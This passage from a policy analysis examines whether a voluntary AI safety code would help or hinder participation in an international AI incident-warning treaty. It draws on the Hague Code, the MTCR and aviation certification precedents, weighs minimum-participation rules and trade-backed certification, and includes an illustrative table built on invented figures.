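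The governments behind the code had not changed it to meet India's complaint about satellite rockets, so the hope of benefits elsewhere seems to have led India to accept a text it had once rejected. This supports the idea that reserved benefits can win over an objector. India's hope was only partly justified. The Nuclear Suppliers Group declined to admit India that same month, and MTCR membership did not guarantee it any technology, because the MTCR's guidelines treat exports to members and non-members alike.

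### How four kinds of state might respond

The table shows how the code would likely affect each kind of state's willingness to join the warning treaty, compared with the same treaty without a code.

| Kind of state | Strengths 1 and 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 | Strength 5 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts of leading developers | Little effect | Slight deterrent | Deterrent, unless they helped write the code | Little added pressure to endorse | Moderate on direction, low on size |
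| Hosts of smaller developers | Little effect | Unclear | Slight attraction if the leading hosts join | Attraction | Low |
| Suppliers of chips or computing sites | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Unclear | Low |
| States with none of these | Little effect | Slight deterrent without outside help | Little effect | Attraction if it brings assistance | Moderate that the code would not deter, low that it would attract |

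The United States and China host most of the leading developers, so most complaints under strength 3 would concern American and Chinese companies. A campaign group abroad could ask the American office to examine an American model, and the case might also reveal problems that American regulators had missed. The Hague Code gives some reason to expect resistance, because many of the states that refused it had missile programmes. Recent American objections to international AI initiatives are another reason, although they seem to be more about the forum than about voluntary standards.

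These two governments might care more about who writes a code than about its content. A code based on practices that American companies have already promised at home would require little of the United States, but the same text might meet more opposition if France or a UN body had drafted it. All of this rests on the behaviour of a few governments, which a change of leadership could reverse.

Canada, France and other hosts of smaller developers would have mixed interests. Testing and outside evaluation take a larger share of a small company's budget, so its government might hesitate to recommend them. But the company would gain if its larger foreign rivals followed the code. Trager and colleagues expect companies under strict regulation to lobby for similar rules elsewhere to get a "level playing field". The code would lose much of its appeal if a leading host stayed out, because it would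 restrain these countries' own companies more than their strongest competitors. Canada and France both signed the Paris call, so neither seems to object in principle to promises by developers. The other hosts of smaller developers may be more cautious.

A code for developers would not apply to a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines or a South Korean one that makes memory chips. It would matter more to suppliers if it also covered data centres. Under the licensing rules that Trager and colleagues sketch, large data centres would have to refuse unlicensed projects and report customers that train frontier models. Even if these rules were only recommended, they could worry a country that attracts data centres with light oversight.

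Suppliers would have more to fear if the reserved benefits included hardware. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the signatories of an AI agreement restrict other countries' access to high-end chips and offer one another technical support. A supplier that joined might then have to stop selling to a good customer, while one that stayed out might lose access to components from the members. Which risk was greater would depend on whether its main customers had joined, and there is no direct evidence of how such governments would choose. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, might be unable to join regardless of what the code required, because most governments do not recognise it as a state.

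For most states, the code would concern only foreign companies. Endorsing it would require almost nothing of them and might help them press those companies for information. Small states without missiles have continued to subscribe to the Hague Code, which suggests that a sensitive subject does not deter states with nothing to disclose. But Bhutan, Lesotho and Nauru had still not subscribed in 2016, probably because the subject was unimportant to them.

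The cost of a complaints office could keep some of these states out, although assistance would probably help, as it seems to with environmental treaties. Trager and colleagues propose that an international body monitor companies for governments that lack the means, and a shared complaints office could work similarly.

### When one absence outweighs many joiners

A code that brought in dozens of small states would do more harm than good if it kept one of the leading hosts out of the treaty. Suppose, using invented figures, that two leading hosts each account for 40% of serious incidents, ten smaller hosts for 1.5% each, and 100 other states for 0.05% each.

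| | Without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|
| Leading hosts that join | 2 | 1 |
| Smaller hosts that join | 8 | 10 |
| Other states that join | 50 | 90 |
| Total parties | 60 | 101 |
| Share of incidents covered | 94.5% | 59.5% |

The code adds 41 parties, but the treaty now covers 35 percentage points less of the incidents it exists to report.

This calculation somewhat overstates the loss. A party whose hospitals or banks suffered an attack could warn the others even if the model came from an outside state. Developers could also report incidents directly, as some have promised to do. A larger membership also means more countries receive the warnings, which matters if the harm spreads. But the developer's home country is usually best placed to give a warning before anyone else has noticed the damage.

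Even if every leading host state joined, they might not co-operate. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the 2022 meeting of the Hague Code's subscribing states ended early because of disputes over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Incident warnings would be more useful if states could deliver them without relying on such meetings.

Negotiators could address the risk with a minimum-participation rule, under which the treaty takes effect only after certain states have ratified it. Smaller hosts would then not have to accept duties that their strongest competitors had avoided. The rule could also push a leading host to join if it wanted warnings from others, because the treaty would not take effect without it.

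However, such a rule gives every listed state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. In the warning treaty, a leading host that disliked the code could refuse to ratify until the others removed it. A threshold based on a share of the world's AI computing power would avoid naming states, but if one country had more than half of that power, a threshold above 50% would still give it a veto.

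Making the code optional deals with the problem more directly. The United States or China could join the treaty and exchange warnings without endorsing the code, while other parties endorsed it among themselves. But states that wanted the code for leverage over the largest companies would lose a reason to join. If the optional trade codes of 1979 are any guide, many governments would also ignore it even without a strong objection.

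Trager and colleagues suggest a similar division, with one set of standards for the whole world and stricter ones for a group of allied countries. They caution that a group acting alone would have less legitimacy and other states would be less likely to follow its standards. Keeping the warnings open to all parties would reduce this problem, because a state could refuse the code without losing its place in the treaty.

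### Certification backed by trade

The proposal by Trager and colleagues goes much further than a voluntary code with reserved benefits. A new International AI Organization would certify countries that have adopted minimum standards into law and can enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

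The method comes from aviation. A UN agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines. The United States separately assesses governments against the agency's standards and can bar a country's airlines if its government falls short. Governments whose airlines want to fly to the United States therefore have a strong reason to comply.

Certification could also require governments to impose the trade restrictions. Countries often fail to punish treaty violations because each hopes that others will bear the cost. This requirement would make punishment automatic, and a government that wanted to avoid it would have to get the rules changed.

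In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major countries could start and that their trade policies would then give others a reason to join. This is plausible for a country that depends on their markets, but less so for a leading host that stays out from the start. If the United States refused, the members would have to ban goods made with American AI, which would hurt many of their own businesses. Trager, Kreps and Harack also acknowledge that if a key state left, others might follow, and the obligation to impose trade restrictions could collapse.

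AI is also harder to keep out than aircraft. A border official can stop a plane, but may be unable to tell which AI model a foreign factory used to design a machine part. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would need further development.

Trade penalties would work badly with a voluntary code. If a state could avoid them just by endorsing the code, it might endorse it and do nothing. Certification avoids this by checking a state's laws and enforcement, but it requires far more of the state and so gives it more reason to object. Dependent countries would probably join under pressure, while a powerful country could still refuse. The proposal is therefore better suited to making standards effective among countries that already accept them than to persuading a reluctant leading host to join.

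### Would helping to write the code make states more willing?

Several governments objected to the Hague Code partly because of how it came about, so negotiators might avoid some refusals by inviting non-members to help write the safety code. Elsig and Milewicz tested a related idea. They argue that diplomats who draft a treaty become attached to its text, feel bound by the concessions they exchanged, and then encourage their governments to sign.

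They could not observe this attachment directly, so they used the number of diplomats a state sent as a proxy. For 13 prominent treaties, they knew the size of each delegation, usually at the start of the talks. Each additional delegate was associated with a 1.5% to 5.3% higher rate of signing, depending on which other factors they controlled for. Five more delegates would correspond to a rate 8% to 29% higher. The lower estimates come from the model with the most controls and are probably closer to the truth.

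Even that estimate may overstate the effect of an invitation. A government that already likes a proposed treaty has reason to send more people to negotiate it. Elsig and Milewicz show that delegation size is only weakly related to a country's wealth and power, but it could still reflect prior interest in the treaty. The states in their data also chose their own delegations, whereas a state that accepts an invitation out of politeness may send one junior official.

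The effect did not extend reliably to ratification. Countries with larger delegations ratified faster in the simplest model for the 13 treaties, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for political system, legal tradition and income. Diplomats have less influence once a treaty reaches parliament. This is a serious limit for the warning treaty, because a state that had signed but not ratified would have no duty to send warnings.

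The Hague Code is a discouraging precedent. China, India, Israel and Pakistan all attended the negotiations in Madrid in June 2002, and none subscribed that November. The drafters had weakened the text earlier that year, changing "obligations" to "general measures" and "incentives" to "cooperation". But the members of the MTCR, the missile exporters' group, had written the original draft in 2000 and 2001, before the wider negotiations began. That may be why Pakistan still called the process discriminatory.

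Non-members might respond better if they helped write the code from the first draft and kept a say in revisions. Trager and colleagues propose reserving seats on their organisation's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, alongside seats for other states. A similar arrangement for the safety code could reassure the United States and China that others would not tighten it without them. It would also let them keep the code weak, making it less useful to the states that hoped to hold American and Chinese companies to it.
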